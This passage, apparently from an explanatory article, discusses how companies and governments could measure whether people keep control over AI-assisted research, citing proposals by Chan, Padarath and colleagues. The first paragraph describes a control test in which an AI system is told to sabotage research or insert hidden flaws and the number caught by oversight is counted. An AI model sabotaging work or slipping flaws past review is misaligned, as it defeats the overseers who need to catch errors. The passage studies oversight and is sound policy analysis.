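Other measures would show whether people could still intervene. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research or insert hidden flaws, then counts how often its normal oversight catches these attempts. Companies could also record how many errors in AI-written work people find only after the work is in use, and which actions AI systems may take without approval. If AI's role in major decisions grew while more errors escaped review, people would be losing control of the research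 even if its pace had not changed.

Companies will be reluctant to publish the most informative figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive, and suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, perhaps as averages for the whole industry. Companies would agree to averages more easily, but averages could hide one company pulling ahead, which is the case that matters most for a decisive advantage. If four companies improve at the ordinary pace and a fifth at three times that pace, the average is only 1.4 times the ordinary pace. To spot the fifth company, a government would need figures for each company, measured in the same way and at the same time.

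A government would also need a way to check them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require outside evaluations before companies use new systems internally, or place independent auditors inside some companies. American regulators already supervise nuclear plants and banks in similar ways. This access would give a government considerable power over the leading developers. Chan and colleagues also warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow down every company except a favourite.
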